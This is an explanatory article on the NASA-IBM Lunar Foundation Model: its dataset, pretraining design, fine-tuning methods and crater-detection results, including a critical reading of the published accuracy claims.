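# The NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model for mapping craters, lava and ice on the Moon

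## What did NASA and IBM release, and what is it for?

The NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model is an artificial-intelligence model for analysing images and maps of the Moon. NASA and IBM released the model and the data behind it on 10 September 2026 for anyone to download. Its developers trained it on measurements from four missions that have orbited the Moon since 1998, three American and one Japanese. Scientists can adapt it to tasks such as finding craters or estimating where water ice may lie. NASA wants such tools for research and for Artemis, the programme that flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and that NASA hopes will lead to a base there.

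### What the release contains

The core of the release is a checkpoint, a file containing the model's many millions of weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what it computes from a given input. In *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing*, Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues (2026) explain how they built and tested the model. They also supply the code for adapting it to new tasks and the settings of the original training run. A companion paper, *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026), presents the dataset, which aligns more than 30 kinds of lunar image and map on shared grids and includes a set of test tasks with known answers. NASA has since renamed SomBench to NASA Lunar FM Bench, but both papers use the old name.

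The dataset has a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, according to NASA's entry in Amazon's registry of open data. Anyone may copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source, and they can download it from Amazon's servers without an account. The entry also lists the present version as final, so newer observations will not be added. IBM (2026) describes the model as open source. Its weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the code for adapting it is on GitHub, a similar site for software.

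IBM Research and NASA's Goddard, Marshall and Ames centres and headquarters produced the two papers with researchers from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the SETI Institute, the Universities Space Research Association, Howard University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Michael Barker, a specialist in lunar topography at NASA, led the project jointly with IBM. Largely the same people built the model, created the tests and ran them, which matters when interpreting the results.

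To map craters or ice, users must first adapt the downloaded checkpoint with examples of what they want to find. IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon* calls the model "a first pass", and Fraccaro and colleagues stress that they intend it as a reusable base for other work, not as a substitute for physical instruments.

### Why a foundation model?

Most machine-learning tools for the Moon do one job. A team that wants to find craters trains a network on images in which people have marked craters, and a team interested in lava flows has to start again with a new network. With a foundation model, developers train one network on a large, general body of data, and other people then adapt that network to their own tasks.

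The general stage is called pretraining. NASA (2023) describes it as self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to mark craters by hand. The developers hide part of the data for a patch of ground, have the network predict it from the rest, compare the prediction with the real measurement, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Over a very large number of patches, the network learns regularities, such as how the far side of a crater rim tends to continue the near side, or how the shape of a slope relates to the light falling on it.

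In the second stage, fine-tuning, a scientist trains the pretrained network further on a small number of labelled examples for one task. The hope is that the network already encodes most of the useful patterns, so a few examples are enough to link those patterns to labels. Fine-tuning can also require little computing power. For much of their testing, the developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

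This division of labour suits the Moon because there is plenty of lunar data but few labels. NASA's main lunar spacecraft has returned nearly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. According to *Soma*, an earlier conference abstract about the project, the spacecraft returned more data in 16 years than all previous planetary missions combined, and much of it is still unused. The developers cut nearly two million tiles from the archives for pretraining, but they had only 100 labelled images to train on for their test on volcanic features. To make such a label, someone who can recognise the landform has to trace its blurred edge pixel by pixel. Patil and colleagues add that existing labels cluster in well-studied places and on familiar kinds of feature, so a tool that depends on them alone may do worse elsewhere.

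Pretraining on lunar data may still not improve results, because the patterns that help a network fill in missing terrain may not be the ones that separate one landform from another. Starting from a network already pretrained on everyday photographs is a strong and convenient alternative. IBM's most cited comparison is with one such network, SwinV2-B, a general image model pretrained on a collection of photographs called ImageNet. Its pretraining didn't include the Moon, but it fine-tunes well because lunar images also contain edges and textures. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore compare their model with several such networks. They also fine-tune the same architecture from a random start, without any pretraining, to see how much pretraining on lunar data contributed.

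NASA and IBM had already used this approach for earlier models, including Prithvi, a model of the Earth's surface first released in August 2023, and Surya, a model of the Sun. Prithvi is now a family of models that also covers weather. According to NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026), one group soon used Prithvi to predict where locusts would breed in Africa, a use its makers had not imagined, and they hope people will find unexpected uses for the lunar model too. NASA plans one foundation model for each division of its science directorate, according to *From Orbits to Insights*, an earlier progress report on the lunar work.

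The Luxembourg Space Agency had already announced a different lunar model, *Lunar-FM*, in January 2026, calling it the first foundation model dedicated to lunar exploration. IBM describes the NASA-IBM model as one of the first available to the public.

### The Moon as a spacecraft sees it

Asteroids and smaller bodies have hit the Moon for billions of years and ground its surface into regolith, an abrasive layer of dust and broken rock. The dark patches visible from Earth are the maria (Latin for "seas"), which are plains of old lava. AAS Nova's *How Do You Solve a Problem like (Lunar) Maria?* explains that this lava filled ancient craters and hardened. The Moon has no wind, rain or moving plates to erase craters, so older ground has more of them, and geologists estimate the relative ages of two regions by counting their craters.

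Lighting is the main difficulty in interpreting pictures of the Moon. A given spot gets about two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness, and there is almost no air to scatter the light, so shadows are black and sunlit slopes glare. A shallow crater that shows as a sharp crescent of shadow soon after sunrise can nearly vanish when the Sun is overhead. Two photographs of the same place may therefore look less alike than photographs of different places. Patil and colleagues warn that a model can learn the lighting instead of the geology.

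The poles are harder still because the Sun stays close to the horizon there all year. The Moon's axis tilts only about 1.5 degrees, compared with about 23 for the Earth. Small rises cast long shadows, and while some high crater rims are lit almost all the time, some crater floors never receive direct sunlight. Planetary scientists call these floors permanently shadowed regions. According to IBM Research, temperatures in the Moon's shadowed craters can drop to −246 °C. Parts of this ground are cold enough to keep ice. Ordinary photographs show little there, so researchers rely on other measurements, such as surface heights from a laser and temperatures from an infrared sensor.

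Most of the instruments that matter here fly on one spacecraft, NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. It launched in June 2009 and still circles the Moon on a path that passes near both poles, at altitudes between about 30 and 200 kilometres. It carries two types of camera:

| | Wide-angle camera | Narrow-angle cameras (a pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered by one pixel | about 100 m in visible light | about 1 m |
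| What they record | five visible and two ultraviolet bands | a single greyscale band |
| Width of one 512-pixel tile in the dataset | 51.2 km | 512 m |

A football pitch is roughly one pixel in a wide-angle image. In a narrow-angle image it spans about a hundred pixels, and large boulders become visible, but it would take ten thousand narrow-angle tiles to cover the ground in one wide-angle tile. The wide-angle camera is suited to mapping craters a few kilometres across, while spotting anything that might tip over a lander requires the narrow-angle pair.

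### The three priorities

The three initial uses NASA chose for the model match the themes of the test tasks in SomBench: impacts, volcanic history and polar volatiles (substances, such as water, that vaporise easily). Patil and colleagues describe the tasks as illustrations and a starting point, not a full list of what lunar scientists need.

The first use IBM Research describes is mapping small craters. The planetary scientist Stuart Robbins has already catalogued more than two million craters by searching the whole Moon repeatedly by hand, but his catalogue aims to be nearly complete only down to diameters of one or two kilometres. NASA wants to document the smaller ones, especially near the poles. Even a crater 50 metres wide matters to a crew that has to land beside it and drive around it for months. IBM links crater maps to choosing safe landing sites and ground for long-term buildings.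 The floors of polar craters may also offer water and shelter, and sunlight on their brightest rims could power solar panels.

The volcanic priority is mostly scientific. Geologists think that eruptions on the Moon died down about a billion years ago, but some small, oddly textured features called irregular mare patches may be much younger, though their ages are disputed. Barker argues that knowing more about where the patches are and what they are like would improve the chances of settling their ages, which would help show how long the Moon's interior stayed hot. This work is less directly relevant to a long stay on the Moon than mapping craters is. IBM writes that "identifying these changing regions is strategic for future surface operations" but gives no example of an operation that would depend on it. A base planner would presumably want to know what kind of ground the patches are made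 of before building on or near one.

Ice matters most directly to a Moon base. Crews could drink the water or split it into hydrogen and oxygen, using the oxygen to breathe and both gases for rocket fuel, so they would need to bring less from Earth. In the developers' test, the model predicted ice prospectivity, a score from 0 to 1 for how favourable a place is to ice near the surface. It does not detect ice, and the scores it was tested against came from other researchers, who had computed them from maps of temperature, shadow and terrain.

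IBM Research suggests further uses for the model, including sharper temperature maps. Existing thermal maps are coarse, and the simulations that can refine them are slow and need a lot of computing power, so a quick estimate from the model might show which sites deserve a full simulation. This use remains a proposal, as the four tests that Fraccaro and colleagues report cover only craters at two scales, irregular mare patches and ice prospectivity.

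### The claim of "up to 23%"

IBM's announcement claims that the model outperforms widely used methods by up to 23% in identifying features of the lunar surface. It also gives a separate figure for each task, the largest of which is 22%, for ice. CTV News reported the overall claim as features identified up to 23 per cent "more accurately". Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon* and The Next Web's *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model* both give the 23% figure for the ice test.

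The one-point difference is trivial, but what the percentage measures is important. On the ice task, it is the reduction in the average size of the model's errors in predicting the prospectivity score, compared with SwinV2-B. It does not mean that the model found 22% more ice or was right 22% more often. The crater and lava figures also compare the model with SwinV2-B, but they measure how well predicted boxes or outlines overlap the ones that people drew. A large gain on one task is therefore no evidence of a gain on another.

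## How does the model learn from orbital measurements?

SomBench supplies the training data as square tiles of the lunar surface. There are 963,609 wide-angle tiles, each 51.2 kilometres across, and 1,000,113 narrow-angle tiles, each 512 metres across. Each tile combines a photograph taken by the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter with up to about 30 other layers, such as surface height, temperature, radar echoes, mineral content and gravity.

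### What the two million tiles cover

The two sets contain almost the same number of tiles but cover very different areas. The wide-angle tiles have a combined area more than 60 times that of the Moon's surface, because the camera has photographed most places repeatedly under different lighting. The combined area of the narrow-angle tiles is less than 1% of the surface. They are also less varied than that figure suggests, since Patil and colleagues cut all of them from 1,107 images, 675 of which show just ten sites that the orbiter has photographed repeatedly.

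The developers had almost three million narrow-angle images to choose from, but most have only approximate positions. Uncertainty about where the camera was pointing can shift an image by tens of metres, or tens of pixels at this scale, which is enough to put a small crater in the photograph beside the same crater in the terrain model. The developers therefore used only images that the orbiter's camera team had already matched to one another or to a terrain model, and paired them with terrain at three metres per pixel. As a result, the metre-scale half of the training data is well aligned but covers only a small sample of lunar landscapes.

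Published accounts disagree about some of the totals. CTV News and The Next Web report nine instruments, while Patil and colleagues list ten, counting the wide-angle and narrow-angle cameras separately. Counting them as one camera system would give nine. Patil and colleagues also report a dataset of 42.48 terabytes, while Fraccaro and colleagues report about 53 terabytes. The difference may come from how the files are packed, since the two papers give identical tile counts but different file formats. Fraccaro and colleagues also count 1,095 narrow-angle images instead of 1,107.

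### How the developers cut and align a tile

The developers correct each raw photograph for known camera faults, then project it onto a terrain model to remove distortion caused by hills and oblique views. Software then moves a 512-by-512-pixel window across the corrected image. If the window has no missing pixels and the essential layers exist for that area, the software saves a tile and moves the window a full tile width. Otherwise it moves the window only 120 pixels and checks again. Gap-free images are rare near the poles, so there the software accepts any window with some valid data.

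The remaining layers have pixels of anything from 3 metres to 20 kilometres, and few of those sizes divide evenly into a tile. For a tile of width L and a layer with pixels of size r, the software uses

N = round(L / r)

pixels along each side and stretches or shrinks them to the size L / N. Terrain heights at 60 metres per pixel show how this works. On a wide-angle tile, 51,200 / 60 is 853.3, so the layer gets 853 pixels of 60.02 metres. On a narrow-angle tile, 512 / 60 is about 8.5, so it gets 9 pixels of 56.89 metres. The gravity map is so coarse that it has three pixels across a wide-angle tile and a single value for a narrow-angle one. Whatever its resolution, each layer now has the same corners as the photograph, and a point in one corresponds to a known point in all the others.

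Some layers don't cover the whole Moon. The maps of permanent shadow, of near-surface hydrogen and of the depth at which ice would be stable exist only near the poles, and fewer than 1% of the tiles have them. The catalogue lists a layer as absent from a tile if more than 90% of the layer's data is missing there. The developers leave smaller gaps empty because a model could learn from estimates as if they were real measurements.

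### Keeping the test ground separate

Because the photographs overlap, many test tiles would have had near-copies in the training set if the developers had split the tiles at random. The model could then have scored well just by memorising those places.

To avoid this, the developers split the data by location. A standard lunar map grid divides the surface between 82° south and 82° north into 90 zones, with a separate cap at each pole. The developers assign each whole zone to training, validation (checking progress and choosing which version of the model to keep) or testing, and discard any tile that crosses a boundary. They divide the polar caps into separate areas in the same way. Both cameras share one assignment, so a place can't be in the training set at one scale and in the test set at the other. The developers aimed for an 80/10/10 split, but zones hold different numbers of tiles,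 so the actual split was 78.3/12.0/9.7% for wide-angle tiles and 75.1/15.7/9.2% for narrow-angle ones.

The final model learns by predicting data that has been hidden from it, as Fraccaro and colleagues explain. Juan Bernabé-Moreno, who directs IBM Research in Europe, told Engadget that the team divided the Moon into wedges "like an orange" after a first attempt at training had been a "complete disaster". The wedges only determine which ground the model learns from, although Engadget's article gives the impression that they replaced the usual method of hiding part of an image and having the model reconstruct it.

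The 1,000 wide-angle images in the main crater test come from the reserved zones. Patil and colleagues apply the same rule to any other test tiles they take from the pretraining data. It is less clear how the rule applies to the metre-scale crater test, whose images show six of the ten much-photographed sites that also supply pretraining tiles. Neither paper lists which zones those six sites are in. Any overlap would have exposed the model to images of the terrain but not to crater labels, because pretraining doesn't use them.

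### What enters the model as an image, and what as a single number

Of the 30 or so layers, the model receives photographs and terrain as full images and each of the others as one number per tile.

| | Wide-angle tile | Narrow-angle tile | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | five visible and two ultraviolet bands | one greyscale band | image |
| Height, slope and aspect | from 60 m terrain | from 3 m terrain | image |
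| Lighting, viewing angles and location | eight values | eight values | text-like tokens |
| Temperature, minerals, gravity and other maps | up to 28 averages | up to 28 averages | text-like tokens |

Aspect, the compass direction a slope faces, is a circular measurement. Slopes facing 359° and 1° point almost the same way, although the numbers are far apart. The developers therefore store the sine and cosine of the angle, which are each nearly the same for both slopes.

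Reducing a map to one average loses a lot of information in wide-angle tiles. A square 51.2 kilometres across near a pole can contain both a sunlit ridge and a crater floor that never warms up, and the average temperature describes neither. CTV News reports that the model was trained on more than 30 layers of data, which is true only if these averages count as layers. The paper by Fraccaro and colleagues is also inconsistent about the radar and permanent-shadow maps. Its overview of the dataset marks them as pretraining inputs, but its detailed list of the averaged values includes neither.

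### From pixels to codes

Suppose one wide-angle tile contains a worn crater 10 kilometres across, photographed with the Sun low in the east. The model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, so the developers crop the tile to one corner, which here contains the crater. The crop is 25.6 kilometres on each side. They divide it into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch is 1.6 kilometres wide, so the crater spans about six patches. In a narrow-angle image, a patch would be 16 metres wide.

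A separate network called a tokenizer then converts each patch into a code. It works in two steps:

1. An encoder compresses the patch into five numbers.
2. A rounding rule moves each number to the nearest of a few permitted levels. There are eight levels for each of the first three numbers, six for the fourth and five for the last.

The number of possible results is

8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360,

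and each combination is one code. The name of this rounding method is finite scalar quantization. In our tile, a patch of the visible image holds 1,280 brightness values (256 pixels in five colours), and the tokenizer reduces them to a single code out of 15,360. One code might stand for a bright slope with a shadow along its left edge, and another for smooth grey ground, although nobody assigns these meanings in advance.

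To train a tokenizer, the developers attach a decoder that rebuilds the image from the codes alone. They compare the rebuilt image with the original and adjust both networks to reduce the difference. They train nine tokenizers, one for each kind of image: visible, ultraviolet and narrow-angle photographs, and height, slope and aspect at each of the two scales. Part of the comparison uses a small network, pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, to measure how similar the two images are in texture and shape. Those photographs therefore have a minor influence on a model otherwise trained from scratch on lunar data.

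The model predicts codes for image patches instead of pixels. Much of the fine detail in a lunar image is noise, and Fraccaro and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce every pixel uses much of its capacity on detail with little meaning. A code keeps the main structure of a patch and drops most of the rest. Predicting codes also gives the model a well-defined task, because it chooses from a finite set of answers, as in a multiple-choice test.

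The model always learns to predict codes, but it can receive an image either as codes or as patches of the original pixels. The pixels preserve detail that the codes lose. They also make the model easier to use after training, because scientists can supply ordinary images without running a tokenizer.

### Lighting and location as text

The photograph of our crater comes with a record of where the Sun and the spacecraft were when it was taken. The model takes in eight values: the angle of the incoming sunlight, the angle of the camera's view, the angle between those two directions, the compass direction of the Sun, the latitude and longitude at which the Sun was overhead, and the latitude and longitude of the tile's centre.

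The developers divide the range of each variable into intervals, then write a short text label naming the variable and the interval that contains the tile's value. Longitude intervals are a quarter of a degree wide, so if the centre of our tile is at 87.49°, the label gives the interval from 87.25° to 87.50°. A text tokenizer turns the label into a token, the basic unit that the model processes. The averaged map values become tokens in the same way, so the tile might also have a token for moderate titanium content and another for low rock abundance.

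These labels address the lighting problem described earlier. With only an image, a model would have to infer whether a dark patch is a shadow or dark rock. Given the Sun's position too, it can learn which side of a crater should be in shadow. Supplying this information has no drawback, because it exists for every photograph and doesn't reveal where the craters or other features are.

### Predicting what is hidden

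The model's core is a transformer, a type of network that can use information from all the other tokens when representing each one. Its encoder processes the visible part of the tile, and its decoder predicts the hidden part. Each token is labeled with its layer type and position, so the model can relate a patch of terrain height on the crater's rim to the patch of photograph at the same spot.

At each training step, the software decides at random how much of each layer to show and how much to ask for. It draws two sets of fractions, one for the inputs and one for the targets. If the tile has M kinds of layer, the fractions p₁, …, p_M are positive, add up to 1 and follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

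f(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) × ∏ pₘ^(αₘ − 1).

Here B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1, and the values αₘ control how even the division tends to be. Large values give every layer a similar share, while small values give nearly everything to one or two layers. The software converts the fractions into numbers of tokens, and a layer whose share rounds to zero is absent from that step. The software then picks patches at random within each image and hides runs of tokens in the text-like lists.

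The draw determines what the model has to learn from our crater. In one step, the inputs might be mostly terrain heights and Sun angles, and the model must predict how a hollow of that shape looks in the photograph with the Sun low in the east. In another, it might receive the photograph and have to predict the heights, which means inferring shape from shading. If inputs and targets both come mainly from the photograph, it has to fill in the crater's rim from the parts it is given. Over many steps, the model trains on all these tasks and many mixtures of them.

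For each hidden patch, the decoder gives a probability to every one of the 15,360 codes. The training penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct code. If it spread its probability evenly over all the codes, the penalty would be about 9.6. A probability of 50% for the correct code brings the penalty down to 0.7, and complete certainty brings it to zero. The software averages the penalties and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced them.

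Wide-angle and narrow-angle tiles go through this process in the same training run, and the model learns from both with one set of weights. At each step, every processor independently picks a batch of one type or the other, and the software combines the results into one update, so a typical update reflects both scales. No single example contains both a wide-angle and a narrow-angle photograph, so the model never has to match a close-up to the region around it.

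### What is new and what it cost

Most of this design comes from TerraMind, which IBM and the European Space Agency developed for observing the Earth. IBM Research says the team chose it because it can combine different kinds of data at different resolutions and use one kind to fill in gaps in another. The developers kept TerraMind's tokenizer method and training objective but not its weights, so nothing TerraMind had learned about the Earth carried over.

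The two main changes Fraccaro and colleagues made for the Moon were to supply the lighting and viewing angles as inputs and to train on both image scales at once. They have not yet tested how much either change contributes.

The model also uses FlexiViT, a technique that resizes the layer that reads in patches so that users can choose a different patch size after pretraining. In the published tests, the patches are 8 pixels wide instead of 16. A 256-by-256-pixel image then has 1,024 patches, and in a narrow-angle image each patch spans 8 metres of ground. Smaller patches suit small features but take more computation to process.

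The model is small by current standards. Its encoder is a ViT-B, a standard medium-sized transformer for images. It has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. An encoder of this type has about 85 million weights, whereas large language models have many billions. Training ran for 150,000 steps of 1,536 tiles each on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That makes about 230 million examples from about 1.5 million training tiles, so each tile was used about 150 times, with different parts hidden. The final run took 1,100 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or a little under three days. That excludes training the nine tokenizers, converting the images into codes and any earlier attempts.

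### Three ways to adapt the model

To adapt the encoder, a scientist attaches a task head, a smaller network that converts the encoder's numerical description of an image into the required output. The head draws boxes for craters, labels each pixel as inside or outside a patch for irregular mare patches, and gives each pixel a score for ice prospectivity. The head always needs training on labelled examples, but how much the encoder changes during that training varies.

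In full fine-tuning, all the encoder's weights can change. This allows the closest fit to the new task, but with only a few hundred labelled images, it can also erase useful patterns learned in pretraining. The developers reduce that risk by changing the early layers more slowly than the later ones. In the crater tests, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls by 35% with each layer from the last to the first. The first of the 12 layers therefore has a learning rate less than 1% of the last layer's.

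LoRA's small added matrices act as a correction to the encoder's own. A matrix is a grid of weights, and the encoder has many with 768 rows and 768 columns. A matrix W of that size contains

768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

LoRA replaces W with

W + (α / r) × B × A,

where B has 768 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 768 columns. Their product is a full 768 × 768 matrix, so it can adjust every entry of W. But training has to set only the entries of B and A. The number r is the rank, and the developers set it to 16, which gives

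(768 × 16) + (16 × 768) = 24,576 trained values.

That is one twenty-fourth of the original number. The scaling factor α (unrelated to the α in the Dirichlet distribution) is 32 in these tests, so LoRA doubles the product before adding it. The correction can combine only 16 independent patterns of change, whereas full fine-tuning can alter the matrix in any way. For many tasks 16 patterns are enough, because the encoder mostly needs to adjust what it has already learned.

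The third option is to freeze the encoder completely and train only the task head. This takes the least computation and carries the least risk that the encoder will overfit (learn the quirks of a few examples). It works only if the pretrained description already contains the information required for the task.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder weights | all can change | fixed | fixed |
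| Trained values for one 768 × 768 matrix | 589,824 | 24,576 | 0 |
| Task head | trained | trained | trained |

IBM Research writes that LoRA left 90% of the base model's weights frozen. But at rank 16, LoRA would add only about 3% as many weights as a standard ViT-B encoder contains, so the 90% figure may also account for the task head, which can be large.

LoRA lets users store several adaptations in little disk space. A laboratory could keep one copy of the encoder and a small file of corrections for each task, instead of a complete model for craters and another for lava.

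### How the developers test it

The developers run all four of their tests with the same procedure in TerraTorch, an open-source toolkit for adapting models of this kind. Within each test, every model gets the same labelled images for training, validation and testing, and the same measure of success. The models differ mainly in their encoder.

Besides SwinV2-B, the developers compare the model with five other general image networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXtV2-B, DaViT-B and a ViT-B that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of photographs. ResNet-50 is an older design that many researchers still use as a reference point, while the others are newer and usually stronger. For irregular mare patches, they add two networks designed specifically to outline regions in images. The important comparison in each test is with the best of the group, since beating ResNet-50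 alone would mean little.

The random-start control, which skips pretraining, helps show the source of any lead the model has. If the control also beats the general image networks, some of the model's advantage comes from how it handles its inputs, not from pretraining. The developers also include a randomly started ResNet-50, which shows how much ImageNet pretraining helps that network on the same task.

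In the crater and lava tests, the model uses learning rates that vary by layer, while the general image networks and the random-start control use a single rate for all layers. Fraccaro and colleagues chose the varying rates to protect what the model had learned in pretraining, and gave the other networks settings that are common in research on everyday images. The choice is defensible, but SwinV2-B and the other general image networks also have pretrained weights that might benefit from protection. A small lead over them could therefore come partly from the settings.

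The developers run most configurations five times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights of the task head and the order of the training images. They report the average score and the standard deviation, which measures how far the runs typically differ from the average. They advise against ranking one model above another if the gap between their averages is smaller than this spread.

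The spread across the five runs does not capture all the variation due to chance. All five runs use the same test images, so if a small test set happens to suit one model, that model will have an advantage in every run. The pretrained model's five runs also start from the same checkpoint, so these results don't show how much the scores would vary if the developers repeated the pretraining.

### What the model produces when it fills in a map

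Before any fine-tuning, the developers tested whether pretraining had worked by giving the model some layers of a tile, having it generate the others and comparing the results with the real data. To generate several layers, the model produced them one at a time, and each became an input for the next. This keeps the layers consistent with one another, but an early mistake can spread to later layers.

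The easiest check was to have the model generate slope and aspect from terrain height. Slope is how fast the height changes and aspect is the direction in which it falls, so both follow almost entirely from height, and a short program can compute them exactly. The model was never given the formula, but its maps closely matched the real ones at both scales, including the crater rims and ridges.

In a harder check, the developers gave the model the terrain of one place with two different sets of Sun angles and had it generate the visible image for each. The result looked close to the real photograph when the Sun was fairly low. When the Sun was almost at the horizon, the image did not match pixel by pixel, but the shadows fell on the correct side and the brightness changed in the expected direction. This suggests that the model uses the lighting information and doesn't simply produce a typical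 view of the terrain. Fraccaro and colleagues caution that this check of a single location is not a systematic test.

The hardest task was to generate all the other data from one visible image. The model often placed craters and ridges correctly but made the whole surface too high or too low. A crater on a high plateau can look the same as one on a low plain, so the image alone doesn't show the surface's height above a global reference level. Among the averaged map values in the published examples, gravity, roughness and one measure of soil temperature were close to the real values, while others were less accurate. Latitude and longitude were often wrong by tens of degrees.

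So far, no one has measured which parts of these outputs can be trusted. Fraccaro and colleagues present the examples as checks on the training method, chosen to illustrate its strengths and failures, and did not measure the quality of generated maps across the dataset. They warn that the generated layers "should not be interpreted as scientific-grade outputs". A terrain model generated from a single photograph could look realistic even if its heights were wrong by an unknown amount.

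## How well does it find craters?

Fraccaro and colleagues tested crater detection at both image scales. In wide-angle images, the adapted model did somewhat better than every general image network they tried. In narrow-angle images, it matched the best of them. IBM reports a wide-angle lead of "nearly 19%", which is correct on one measure, but the lead is much smaller on others.

### Dating a surface by its craters

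A fresh lava flow has no craters and collects them over time. If geologists know how often impacts happen, they can work out the flow's age from the number of craters per square kilometre. They calibrated the rate with rocks from the Apollo landing sites: laboratories measured the ages of the rocks, and geologists counted the craters on the ground they came from. A widely used curve through those points, the Neukum chronology, is

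N = 5.44 × 10⁻¹⁴ × (e^(6.93 T) − 1) + 8.38 × 10⁻⁴ × T,

where N is the number of craters at least 1 kilometre wide per square kilometre, and T is the age in billions of years. The last term describes a steady rate of impacts. The exponential term describes the much heavier bombardment of the early Moon and is negligible for young ground. A surface 1 billion years old should have about 840 such craters per million square kilometres, one of 3 billion years about 2,600, and one of 4 billion years about 63,000.

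A billion-year-old lava patch as small as 100 square kilometres would have, on average, less than a tenth of one crater that size, so a geologist can date it only by counting smaller ones. Small craters are harder to interpret because rocks thrown out by one large impact can form many of them, and the geologist has to leave these secondary craters out of the count.

### What the Robbins catalogue contains

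Stuart Robbins's catalogue supplies the labels for the wide-angle test. Robbins worked mainly from wide-angle mosaics, traced each rim on screen and fitted a standard centre and diameter to it. Where the lighting made an outline doubtful, he could check it against terrain maps. Patil and colleagues give the totals by size:

| Diameter | Craters in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| 20 km or more | 6,972 |
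| 5 km or more | about 83,000 |
| 1 km or more | 1,296,879 |
| all sizes | 2,033,574 |

Over a third of these craters are less than a kilometre wide, although IBM Research describes the whole set as "more than 2 million large craters". The catalogue includes only some of the Moon's craters below a kilometre. Lowering the minimum width from 5 kilometres to 1 kilometre increases the number of craters about sixteenfold. If lowering it again to 200 metres had the same effect, the Moon would have about 20 million craters at least that wide, ten times as many as the catalogue lists. A 200-metre crater is two pixels wide in a wide-angle image and about 200 in a narrow-angle one, so a complete list would require the narrow-angle archive, which is far too large for people to search by hand.

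### How a program scores a box

A crater detector draws a rectangular box around each crater it finds and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. A scoring program then compares the box with the labelled one, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Suppose the labelled box is 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws one of the same size two pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80 / 120, or 0.67. This counts as a hit if the threshold is 0.50 and as a miss if it is 0.75. The same two-pixel error on a crater 40 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.90, which passes both thresholds. A detector whose errors are the same number of pixels at every crater size therefore scores lower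 on small craters.

Average precision (AP) combines hits, misses and false alarms in one number. The program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and goes down the list. At each box it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of labelled craters found so far. For an image with four labelled craters and five predicted boxes, the list might look like this:

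| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 4 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

AP is roughly the precision measured each time the detector finds a new crater, averaged over all the labelled craters, with craters it never finds counted as zero. In this example, AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. AP@50 requires an IoU of at least 0.50 for a hit, and AP@75 requires at least 0.75. The main score, mAP (mean average precision), is the average of AP at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

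The strictest thresholds lower mAP considerably. A detector that found every crater and raised no false alarms, but always drew boxes with an IoU of 0.67, would score 1 at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and 0 at the other six, for an mAP of 0.40. A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a detector finds a quarter of the craters.

### The 100-metre test

The developers divided the 1,000 wide-angle tiles into 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The test tiles contain 11,384 labelled craters, with a median width of about 1.7 kilometres. Patil and colleagues chose only images taken with the Sun 10 to 30 degrees above the horizon, when shadows make the relief easier to see.

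Every network passes its description of the image to the same kind of task head, Faster R-CNN. This head first proposes regions that might contain a crater, then identifies which of them do and adjusts the boxes around the craters. Fraccaro and colleagues trained each network once with all the training images and once with half of them.

| Network | mAP, half the data | mAP, all the data | AP@50, all the data | AP@75, all the data |
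|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, LoRA | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.618 | 0.226 |
| The model, full fine-tuning | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.616 | 0.217 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.602 | 0.203 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.603 | 0.201 |
| Random-start control | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.560 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.529 | 0.176 |
| The model, frozen encoder | 0.162 | 0.187 | 0.458 | 0.132 |

With all the data, the model with LoRA scores 0.016 higher in mAP than SwinV2-B. The standard deviations are 0.002 and 0.005, so the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of seeds. The pretrained encoder has to be adapted to locate craters well. When it is frozen, the model does worse than every other network in the test, including a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

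AP can't be higher than the share of craters a detector finds, so an AP@50 of 0.618 means the NASA-IBM model found at least about 62% of the labelled craters, counting even its least confident boxes. By the same reasoning, SwinV2-B found at least 60%. The gap between the two models is wider at the stricter threshold, which suggests that the NASA-IBM model's main advantage is that its boxes fit the craters more closely.

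Tighter boxes matter for dating surfaces from crater counts. At a threshold of 0.50, a perfectly centred box can be 41% too wide and still count as a hit, while at 0.75 the limit is 15%. Because small craters far outnumber large ones, errors in width distort the counts. With the size distribution in Robbins's catalogue, a detector that measured every crater 10% too wide would count about 18% too many craters above a given size.

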